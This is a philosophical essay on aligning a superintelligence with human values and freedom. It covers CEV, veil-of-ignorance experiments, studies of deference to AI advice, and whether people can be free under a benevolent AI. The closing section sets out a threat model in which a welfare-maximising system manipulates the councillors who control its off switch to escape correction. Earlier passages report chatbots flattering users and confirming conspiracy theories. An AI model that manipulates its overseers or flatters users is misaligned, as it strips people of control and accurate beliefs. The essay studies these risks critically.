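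Majorities can cause similar trouble in today's systems. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers don't notice an insult to a small minority, a system that learns from their average rating may treat the insult as harmless. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests giving more weight to the people the harm would affect, who often know more about it.

A more radical solution is to base the system on each individual's wishes, so that no majority can overrule anyone. Yudkowsky calls this a "one-way hatch" because a collective system can decide to hand power to individuals, but people could not together redesign a system built on individual wishes. Any mistake about who counts as an individual, or how individuals may affect one another, would be permanent. He gives the example of a baby, who has no wish to become an adult. A system that followed only the baby's extrapolated wishes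 might turn it into a strange super-infant, and its parents would have no say.

A reader, Christian Rovner, objected that he wanted people to have power over themselves, not over others. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, but he wasn't sure enough of libertarianism to rule out coercion for everyone.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker than it looks, because a majority can also make a mistake irreversible. If 80% of people permanently exclude the other 20%, the people left out have no way back in. Anyone who wants to keep mistakes reversible therefore has a reason to forbid permanent exclusion from the start. Yudkowsky would count that rule as one more value imposed by the programmers, but the decision to let majorities exclude people permanently is also a value the programmers impose.

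### Animals and digital minds

CEV consults only human beings. Yudkowsky would let them decide later whether to extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees. Critics compare this with a version of CEV that consulted only men. On reflection, men might want to treat women as equals, but women would be unwise to depend on it. Animals have even less reason for confidence, given how people treat them on factory farms.

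Suppose a farming method gives 10 million people one unit of benefit each and does one unit of harm to each of a billion hens. If people would, on reflection, give a hen's suffering 0.5% of the weight of their own, the method has a net benefit of 5 million units, but it has a net harm of 990 million if the hens count equally in their own right.

A future civilisation might run huge numbers of digital minds in simulations or inside other programs. If these minds can suffer and people don't care, a system that faithfully did what people wanted could cause more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

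Animals and digital minds are difficult to consult directly, however. A hen wants food and space, but it is hard to say what she would want if she "knew more". If every digital mind had a vote, anyone who could make a trillion copies of one could outvote humanity. Designers could avoid both problems by having the system give weight to their welfare without asking how they would vote, much as a court protects a baby's interests. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of mind.

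### Principles that people with different moralities could accept

Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not make it fair to build that theory into AI. Every major moral theory has some implications that most people find hard to accept. Someone who found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Using a powerful technology to enforce the theory would then be a form of domination.

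He also doubts that designers can avoid the problem by adding up what people say they want. Some people want to hurt others, and people who have always been poor may ask for little because they have learned to expect little.

Gabriel looks instead for principles specific to AI that people could accept for different reasons. A Christian might support a right not to be tortured because human life is sacred, and a utilitarian because torture causes suffering. For this reason, he finds human rights promising. But rights against violence, which have wide support, leave many questions unanswered, while rights to food, housing and health care would give a system more guidance but have less support. On the flood plain, a right against physical interference would rule out moving people by force (option C) but might not rule out secretly arranging the news they see (option B).

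Agreement on principles can also be weaker than it looks. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found broad agreement on five principles, including transparency, privacy and fairness, but disagreement about what they meant. Few of the guidelines came from Africa or from South and Central America.

Gabriel considers two other methods. Voting would show that people had actually endorsed the principles, which matters for a system that makes decisions for whole countries. The veil of ignorance would show what people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, social position or moral beliefs. He expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. A strong version of this last principle would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before anyone could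 call it aligned.

A religious believer may ask why she should be bound by what she would choose if she forgot her faith. Gabriel can answer that everyone else has to set aside their beliefs too. That makes the procedure even-handed, but it doesn't give her a reason to think her faith is irrelevant to how a superintelligence should treat her.

### Testing the veil of ignorance

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant to follow. They recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant belonged to a group of four who harvested trees for a cash bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the players with the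 worst fields or help those with the best fields, which would yield the most trees. Some chose before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

| Study | People recruited | Version of the game | Odds ratio for helping the worst off, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | 2.2 |
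| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" in place of descriptions | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if 50% of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, about 72% of those behind the veil would do so. The figure of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

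The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the worst off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the principle of collecting the most trees. When they stood to lose by it, 29% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 33% of the others.

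Weidinger and colleagues think that concern for fairness explains these choices better than fear of getting a bad field. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst off will naturally call that choice fair. People behind the veil also favoured the worst off in study 4, where the other players were bots and there was nobody to treat unfairly. Study 5 found no significant effect, which suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" were partly responsible for the effect in the other studies.

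The game also offered only two principles. In an earlier experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on one of four principles for distributing income before they knew what their own would be. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated it with groups of AI agents, and then compared agents built on Chinese and US language models:

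| Principle | Student groups | AI groups, main experiment | AI groups, Chinese models | AI groups, US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the lowest income as high as possible | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

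Only one student group chose the principle closest to Rawls's, and only one chose the principle closest to Harsanyi's. Most groups wanted a high average with a minimum that nobody could fall below. For the three town projects, that principle with a minimum of 30 would rule out the harbour and select the roads.

People may lean further towards Harsanyi's view when lives are at stake. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that veil-of-ignorance reasoning made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. If you are equally likely to be any of six people, and sacrificing one would save the other five, the sacrifice gives you a five in six chance of surviving. The veil can stop people from favouring themselves, but it does not determine how they weigh a small chance of disaster.

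Critics also doubt that people can set aside who they are. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that language models might help, because they have no single class, gender or nationality and their training draws on many moral traditions. But Deck and colleagues found that groups built on Chinese models chose to raise the lowest income in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for US models. When the researchers described the agents' roles in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. Designers who asked an AI what was fair would therefore still be choosing whose values to include when they picked the model and the language.

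## Deferring to a wiser system while running one's own life

If designers settle these choices well and the system's judgment is better than ours on almost everything, following its advice would usually turn out well for us. But someone who always follows it may no longer be running their own life, and a system that acts on its judgment without asking leaves people even less to decide.

### When to follow better advice

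A hypothetical resident has to answer many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a crack in a wall is dangerous. She is right 70% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the system will be right in about 89% of those disagreements. If she always follows the system, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right 82.5% of the time.

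The track-record argument supports the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace your own reasons entirely. Lange (2025) rejects this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Users may assume that the system has already considered everything they know, and its answers may lack the hesitation that reveals a human expert's mistakes. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis also gives up her own reasoning without receiving any to replace it.

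Lange thinks people should weigh the system's verdict together with their own reasons. In practice, they would follow a reliable system by default but hold back in four cases:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user knows something relevant that the system probably hasn't considered.

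For example, a resident who can see the flood wall crumbling shouldn't trust a forecast that assumes the wall will hold.

These exceptions are sensible for today's systems, but they would rarely apply to a superintelligence. No human expert would be as reliable, and the superintelligence would probably know about the wall. As systems improve, Lange's advice gets closer to the view Lange rejects. But Lange is writing about what to believe, and a resident who completely accepts the system's forecast still has to decide whether her home is worth a 2% risk of death.

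*AI as IA* (2025) describes two ways an adviser could help with that decision. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose a moral adviser that is better informed than any human expert. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer a Socratic partner, which prompts people to think more carefully for themselves. The first might tell the resident to leave, while the second might ask her what she would miss if she moved and whether her children would agree. She would understand her reasons better after the second conversation, but she might make a worse decision.

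*AI as IA* predicts that if superintelligent moral advisers become possible, superintelligent practical advisers will too. People might consult several practical advisers and then ask the moral adviser to help balance the recommendations, thereby delegating even the choice of which advice to follow.

### Help that leaves nothing to decide

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky considers help that goes beyond advice. People run their own lives by steering the future towards what they want, and a helper steers it in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't predict or control enough to settle everything, so the person they are helping always has something left to do, but a superintelligence might leave that person with nothing to do.

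Yudkowsky sees two dangers. The system's help may be so strong that the outcome no longer depends on your choices, or you may trust it so much that you stop trying, like some heirs to a $100 million trust fund. The system could address the second danger by pretending it wouldn't help, but he rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe they do.

His main example concerns the first danger. A system makes sure you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. On one view, you earned 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your work made no difference, because if you had done nothing, the system would have predicted that and given you the whole million.

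A different system gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do and lets you keep what you earn, so you end up with $1,999,750. The table compares the two and adds a compromise between them:

| What the system does | You work | You don't work | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Makes up half of any shortfall | $999,875 | $500,000 | $499,875 |
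| Gives you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it steers you less because each dollar you earn still leaves you with a dollar more. The middle row shows that self-direction comes in degrees. A system can protect people from the worst results of their choices and still let those choices make a large difference.

Someone might object that the first system gave you $250 and then left, so if you stopped working now, that is all you would have. The reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. People who take just the closed box reason that if they were going to take both, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the closed box empty. Likewise, if you were going to stop working, the system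 would have given you $1,000,000 at the start.

A harder objection is that this makes the value of help depend on how the helper reasons. Suppose the second system gave you $1,000,000 because it had predicted your earnings and wanted you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift, your work and the final sum are the same as before, but now your work makes no difference. It seems strange to mind this, and a system would struggle to satisfy people who care about the exact steps in its thinking.

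Yudkowsky accepts that people care how the results in their own lives come about, and he thinks this matters. He wouldn't mind who cured cancer or how they did it. A reader of the essay suggested asking what the system would have done if you had worked more or less hard, which makes the condition clearer and easier to check. For example, if hard workers and idlers all finished with exactly $1,000,000, their work clearly made no difference.

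The same test applies to votes. Suppose a second town on the flood plain votes to leave, and the system only counts the votes. If the system would have secretly changed the residents' minds had it foreseen a vote to stay, then the vote didn't decide the outcome, even though the residents got what they voted for.

### A few rules without exceptions

Yudkowsky draws his remedy from law, where courts often follow earlier decisions even when a judge could improve on them, because people can then predict the law and plan around it. He proposes that a superintelligence might likewise give the world better basic rules, keep them stable and understandable, and otherwise leave people alone. He points out that people pray to gods, who might make an exception for them, but they deal with gravity by learning how it works and using that knowledge to fly.

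Yudkowsky's essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) suggests that a "Nice Place To Live" would have a small set of universal rules that people could learn in a reasonable time and use to predict and change their world. He means rules that work like laws of nature, not legal regulations. He would like to replace one rule we live under now, that people age, grow weaker and die.

One rule for the flood plain might be that floodwater never rises faster than people can walk away from it. The town would still have a real decision to make, because a flood would destroy its houses. If 50 residents couldn't walk and would still drown in a flood, the rule would cut expected deaths from 100 to 5.

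The system could save those 50 as well by making an exception whenever someone was in danger. But people might then wait to be rescued, and they could no longer predict what would happen if they stayed. Anyone who supports this scheme has to accept some preventable deaths so that everyone can plan their own lives. Even with the rule, residents may rely too much on help and stop preparing for floods because they know they can leave.

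Some readers doubted that the rules could be simple. The rules people would most want, such as one against seriously hurting children, involve complicated ideas, so applying them might take intelligence. People would then live under the judgment of an alien mind. One reader suggested making this mind seem like a person, because we are good at predicting people. Someone pointed out in reply that we predict judges by reasoning much as they do, which would work less well with a mind cleverer than ours. The proposal for simple rules therefore suits basic physical protections better than rules about manipulation or fairness. It would also fail to satisfy the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that nobody can be free under a superintelligence that has the power to interfere, even a benevolent one.

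### What people say and what they would want

Background rules limit how a system intervenes, but its designers must still decide whether it should ever act on what people would want when that conflicts with what they say they want. In his essay on CEV, Yudkowsky calls this an "obvious moral hazard" when people do it to one another. We are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere in their lives "for their own good". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out someone's deeper wishes while that person protested. He thinks that in everyday life you should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, with exceptions for cases such as parents and children.

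Yudkowsky doesn't extend this caution to a superintelligence, which could predict Fred much better than other people can. But Fred has another reason to be wary, because a good system, a faulty system and a company using either one for its own purposes could all tell him that he would agree if he understood. If he can't follow the explanation, he can't tell which of them is right. Letting his refusal stand protects him from the bad ones, though he sometimes loses the good one's help.

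How the system helps also matters. In the diamond example, Fred asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. If the system would secretly move the diamond into whichever box he picked, his choice would make no more difference than your work did under the $1,000,000 target. If it opened both boxes and let him look, he would still get the diamond, but through his own choice. Showing people the facts works when they lack information, but it doesn't settle what to do about residents who have heard the warning and still want to stay.

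The system could instead avoid judging what is good for people and just keep as many options open to them as possible. Taken too far, this can work against the people it is meant to help. An autopilot designed this way may keep hovering when the pilot wants to land, because landing rules out other places the aircraft could go. People often close off options on purpose, for instance by marrying or settling in one town.

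The system would also need to decide which options count. Cutting an apple into eight pieces gives you more things to pick up, but you can no longer have a whole apple. On the flood plain, a system that counted future options might move everyone by force (option C), much like one that maximised years of self-directed life. It would then be as paternalistic as a system that maximised their safety, though it would measure their good differently.

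### Machines that police our values

A system might also interfere to make people treat one another better. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, think safety may require this. Humans readily ignore the suffering of strangers, and a superintelligence that did the same would be very dangerous. People couldn't safely trust even their own group's system if they had taught it that some suffering doesn't matter. Price and Vold therefore want machines that are morally better than we are, and such machines may discourage things we now take for granted, such as favouring our own group.

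Price and Vold think we are better off without some freedoms, such as the freedom to keep slaves, put children to work in factories or smoke in restaurants. But they worry about living in "a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so well made that we don't notice them. A small version of the problem is close. An AI that allocated health-care resources might be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

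If a superintelligence is going to restrict some kinds of behaviour, it would be much better for it to do so openly and in ways people can reverse. People argued about smoking bans, can see when one applies to them, and can campaign to repeal it, but they can't do any of this with a limit they don't know about.

The robots in *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from harm by restricting their liberty, are an extreme case. Yudkowsky doubts that careless developers would produce such a world, and thinks they would be much more likely to kill everyone. The story is a better warning for developers who solve the technical problems but leave liberty out of the system's goals.

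### Submitting to a morally better system

The conflict is sharpest if a superintelligence that seems morally better than us concludes that humanity should give up its future. D'Alessandro offers four reasons for putting human safety first in that case.

People have reason to refuse a system's proposal for their extinction or its own permanent rule, even if the system seems moral. They can usually reverse a safety measure, but they couldn't reverse either of these outcomes. If they refuse now, they can still agree later, once they know more. They should also doubt that the system is as moral as it seems. It will be right only if its designers chose the correct moral rules and trained it to hold them, and if it applies those rules correctly and approximates well when the exact answer would take too long to work out. If each of these four conditions has an independent 90% chance of holding,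 the chance that they all hold is only about 66%.

This is the strongest of the four reasons, but it doesn't always favour refusal. People can die because they rejected good advice, as the flood shows, so waiting makes sense only when a mistake would be much worse than the delay. D'Alessandro doesn't treat safety as an absolute priority either, since he doesn't rule out building an AI that would kill five people to perfect a technology that dramatically improved human life.

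His next reason is that morality may not settle what we should do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, in which Andrea can stay at home for university and support her struggling family, or attend a distant college that is important to her plans. Dorsey thinks morality requires her to stay, but that going would still be appropriate, all things considered. Humanity might likewise have non-moral reasons to continue, such as finishing projects that take many generations. The argument is less convincing when others have much more at stake than Andrea's family does.

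D'Alessandro cites Bostrom's wish to keep a small corner of the universe for people, despite the loss of happiness that Häggström objected to. In a 2021 paper with Carl Shulman, Bostrom gives other reasons for letting humans go on existing, including the chance of moral error and the need to reflect different moral views. The chance of moral error partly answers Häggström, because keeping some people alive guards against the possibility that the theory behind hedonium may be wrong. But the more happiness we would lose according to the theory, the more doubtful the theory has to be to justify this precaution.

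D'Alessandro also points out that there may be no objective moral truths. Moral rules might then have no more force than strong social conventions, but people would still have practical reasons to protect their future. This argument won't persuade someone who is certain that such truths exist, though few people are entitled to be that certain.

The last reason comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted aliens who know our history well. They understand that our prejudices will never improve, and that this part of the universe will get better only once we are gone. If morality consists only of principles that apply to all rational beings, and the aliens understand those principles better than we do, it is hard to say why we should resist them. Williams thinks we would be right to resist anyway, because loyalty to humanity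 has moral weight of its own.

One worry is that people have used loyalty to their own group to defend terrible things. Slaveholders could have appealed to it against abolitionists, and Price and Vold hope that machines will help us overcome such favouritism. But abolitionists wanted slaveholders to change, while the aliens want humans to disappear. One can think that people may refuse to help destroy themselves without thinking that they may ignore all moral criticism from outside. So Williams's example supports resisting a superintelligence whose goal is to remove us, but gives little support to rejecting a superintelligence's advice to treat animals better.

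### How far people already defer

To refuse a wiser system, people would also need a habit of independent judgment. Some recent studies suggest that they easily set their own judgment aside, even with systems that often make mistakes.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems designed to tempt them into wrong answers. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. They used it on more than half of the problems. In the first of three experiments, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Using the AI also made people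 more confident, even after errors.

On these figures, an assistant that is right more than 37.5% of the time would improve people's accuracy overall (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). The results therefore show that many people didn't check the AI, not that they should have ignored it. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done on each problem didn't eliminate this pattern. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was almost always wrong, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a reliable one.

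Moral questions are closer to the flood-plain decision. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an online experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's answers, whether or not it came with an argument. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice with a bad justification, so people don't simply accept whatever a chatbot recommends.

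People also report acting on AI advice in their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, but the advice group's well-being was ultimately no better than the control group's. These results are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice, so the 75.6% figure may overstate the AI's influence on major decisions.

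In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the final sample of 572 included people who could win £97 in a lottery and had to decide beforehand how much of it to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

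ChatGPT may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked it directly how much to give, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged only £36.70, and it endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This kind of adviser leaves people's decisions unchanged partly by telling them they are already right.

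Longer use may change whom people turn to. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Participants became increasingly willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell during the study in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had details from a questionnaire they had filled in. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who didn't.

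The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary use. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study defines people as disempowered if they come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

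One example is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Deference alone is not a problem of this kind. Neither is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars, as long as people can still see their situation accurately and act on their values.

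Since conversations seldom reveal what a person truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment:

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
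| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | below 1% |

The severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them showed no regret. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always return to tell the chatbot.

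In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues think this may show a weakness in training AI on short-term preferences, but they also consider the possibility that people have a lasting desire to defer. If people do, a superintelligence that gave them what they wanted would gradually take over more of their decisions. Its designers would have to choose between respecting that wish and protecting people's ability to run their own lives.

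## Whether people can be free under a benevolent superintelligence

Even if the designers get this balance right, and the system leaves people every decision they want to make for themselves, it could still take any of those decisions back. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if our owners were kind, because they would still have power over us.

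### What makes someone a master

The argument relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination, which revives an old republican idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the idea in classical Rome, Renaissance Italy, seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century America, where republicans thought that even a benevolent and protective despot took away people's freedom. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit gives three conditions for domination. One party dominates another to the extent that:

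1. it is able to interfere with the other's choices
2. it can do so arbitrarily
3. the choices are ones that the other could otherwise make.

Interference is "arbitrary" here if nothing forces the interferer to respect other people's interests as those people see them. In one of Pettit's examples, you ask a neighbour to keep the key to your liquor cabinet and return it only at a day's notice. If you want a drink tonight, the neighbour will stop you, but on terms that you set and can change. A neighbour who took the key without asking, for the sake of your health, would dominate you even if you felt better for it.

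A speed limit interferes with drivers every day, but it doesn't dominate them if they can challenge it. Pettit therefore requires that people can effectively contest what a government does, through public discussion open to everyone. As Sparrow puts it, power has to be "hostage to reason". Officials must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop officials who fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing the government.

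In the flood plain case, all three conditions hold even if the system accepts the vote (option A), because nobody can hold it accountable to the residents.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. An employee whose boss can fire her on a whim may laugh at all the boss's jokes. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence in the same way, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might react. This test is less reliable than the three conditions because it assumes that people usually notice when someone dominates them. Residents who never think about the system's power might pass the test even though the system could overrule them at any moment.

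### Whether friendliness could be enough

Sparrow argues that a friendly system would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this was good for us, because people are free only if their freedom would survive a change of mind by whoever is more powerful.

If the system worked like a civil service, finding the most efficient way to do what people had discussed and decided, it would meet only half of the requirement. It would respond to reason, but people couldn't stop it if it ever ceased to do so. Writers on friendly AI generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they worry so much about its motives. Sparrow still sees some merit in the civil service model, since AI can clearly be a useful tool.

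The remaining reply is to build a system that will never turn against us. Sparrow argues that a system that could harm us if it wanted to still dominates us, even if it never wants to, whereas one designed so that it cannot want to harm us would preserve our freedom. But he says that this second kind of system might not count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent, and that we probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence. He adds that things would be more likely to go wrong if the system's fixed idea of our interests differed from our own.

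His argument is weakest here. He set out to show that a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree, but he concedes that one kind wouldn't and argues that it would be hard to build. Whether that kind counts as an agent makes little difference, because people would want a machine that cured diseases and forecast floods either way.

It is also unclear why a motive that can't change protects freedom while one that merely never will change does not. Limits on human power depend on motives too. Your neighbour returns the key because the friendship matters to him, and a government backs down because it fears a revolt. A republican can answer that citizens have some influence over these motives because they can end a friendship, go on strike or vote a government out. They might have no comparable influence over a superintelligence.

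In another way, the concession goes too far. Pettit requires that power follow people's interests as they judge them. A system that could not want to harm the residents might still move them by force (option C) because it thought this was good for them. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to override their judgment, and its designers would again have to define manipulation and coercion without gaps.

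### Luck's comparison with God

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) uses air travel to explain why the best case matters so much. Most people are willing to fly because the best case is that they arrive safely. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived, they could decide to stay at home without asking how often planes crash. Likewise, if the best superintelligence we could hope for would still enslave us, we might not need to work out the other risks before deciding against building one.

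Luck then puts God in the place of the friendly AI:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. God could interfere arbitrarily in our choices, and would therefore dominate us.
4. So we should not want God to exist.

The comparison is a challenge to people who think it would be good if God existed, and it doesn't depend on God existing. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would always know the best thing to do, and no irrational influence could prevent it from acting on that knowledge, so it would be perfectly good.

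Anyone who accepts the argument about AI but rejects the one about God needs to find a relevant difference between them. Luck looks for one in each of the points that Sparrow makes:

| Possible difference | Friendly superintelligence | God |
|---|---|---|
| Good intentions | Benevolent, but people don't control how it interferes | Perfectly good, but people don't control how God interferes |
| Consulting people first | People could not overthrow it | People could not overthrow God |
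| Inability to want harm | Might not count as an agent | Cannot want anything immoral, but usually counts as an agent |
| The eyeball test | Not our equal | Even further from being our equal |

Luck concludes that none of these separates the two cases. The third row also weakens one of Sparrow's doubts. Most people cannot genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. A superintelligence that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too.

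Sparrow accepts that a being that could not want to act against our interests would leave us free. He could therefore argue that God doesn't dominate us, if God's perfect goodness guarantees this, while any AI we could really build probably would. Someone who keeps to Pettit's definition can't make this argument, because God might still overrule our own view of what is good for us.

A republican could also accept the conclusion and hope that there is no God. Or they could point out that nobody has to decide whether to build God. God is good by definition, whereas a company that makes a superintelligence can only predict that it will be good. Someone could be glad to live under a perfectly good God and still object to a company trying to make one.

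### Whether people should want to be completely free

Luck thinks the mistake is in the first premise, and compares two futures to show this. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves, luxury slowly corrupts them, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In the first future, the system can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against human interests and stops the attack. The second future is better, even though the system dominates humanity.

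We should therefore want to be "optimally free", which means as free as possible under a power that interferes only when interfering is right. Luck doesn't think every wrong justifies interference. It would be a mistake to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of good care and intimacy. Gheaus still thinks parents should dominate their children as little as they can.

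The example of the aliens is persuasive partly because the victims are outsiders. Republics also stop people from attacking others, but through courts and police that citizens can challenge. In the example, all of humanity is corrupt, so any check that people controlled would fail. This is an argument for a power that people can't control, but it applies best when others need protection from us. On the flood plain, it supports moving the children more than moving adults who have chosen to risk their own lives. Parents' power over children is also easier to accept than the system's power over the residents, because children grow up, while the residents would never catch up with the system.

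Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have this power. The residents couldn't tell in advance, since a system that interferes only for good reasons and one that is about to make a terrible mistake may behave identically until the mistake. So Luck gives a reason to think domination might be worth accepting, but does not show that people would be fully free under it. Sparrow also allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become AI's pets, as long as we recognise this as a threat rather than a promise.

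A superintelligence might also free people from other masters. Luck quotes Pettit's remark that perhaps only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he describes. A friendly superintelligence could end slavery, remove tyrants and protect workers from abusive bosses. Many people would then have one distant master instead of several close ones. Since Pettit thinks domination comes in degrees, a republican could count this as progress for those people, though it would be a loss for anyone already living in a well-run democracy.

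### Why good ethics inside the system leaves its power in place

This dispute shows a limit to what designers can achieve by choosing the system's ethics. A consequentialist system accepts the town's vote if it gives liberty enough weight, and a rule-based system accepts it because its rules forbid manipulation and force. In both cases, the residents' safety depends on something inside the system that they don't control. Good character and obedience have the same limitation, and obedience also gives power to whoever issues the orders. By Pettit's standard, better ethics therefore can't make people free, because they would still have a master, even if a better one.

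The choice still matters a great deal. A slave is much better off with a kind owner than a cruel one.

A good goal may even lead a system to undermine outside checks. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers a system that is certain of its goal and sees no value in having people correct it. Such a system would regard people's power to stop it as a risk to the goal. If its goal is human welfare, it can't remove this risk by killing everyone, but it might manipulate the few people who control the off switch.

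Suppose the ten members of the town council can switch off the system that serves all 5,000 residents. The system aims to maximise the town's total well-being, and it treats manipulating a councillor as equivalent to destroying all of that councillor's well-being. If everyone is equally well off, manipulating all ten reduces the total by 0.2%. The system would still manipulate them if escaping their control increased the total by more than 0.2%. Giving every adult a vote on the switch would increase that loss, though in a close vote the system might need to manipulate only a few hundred people.

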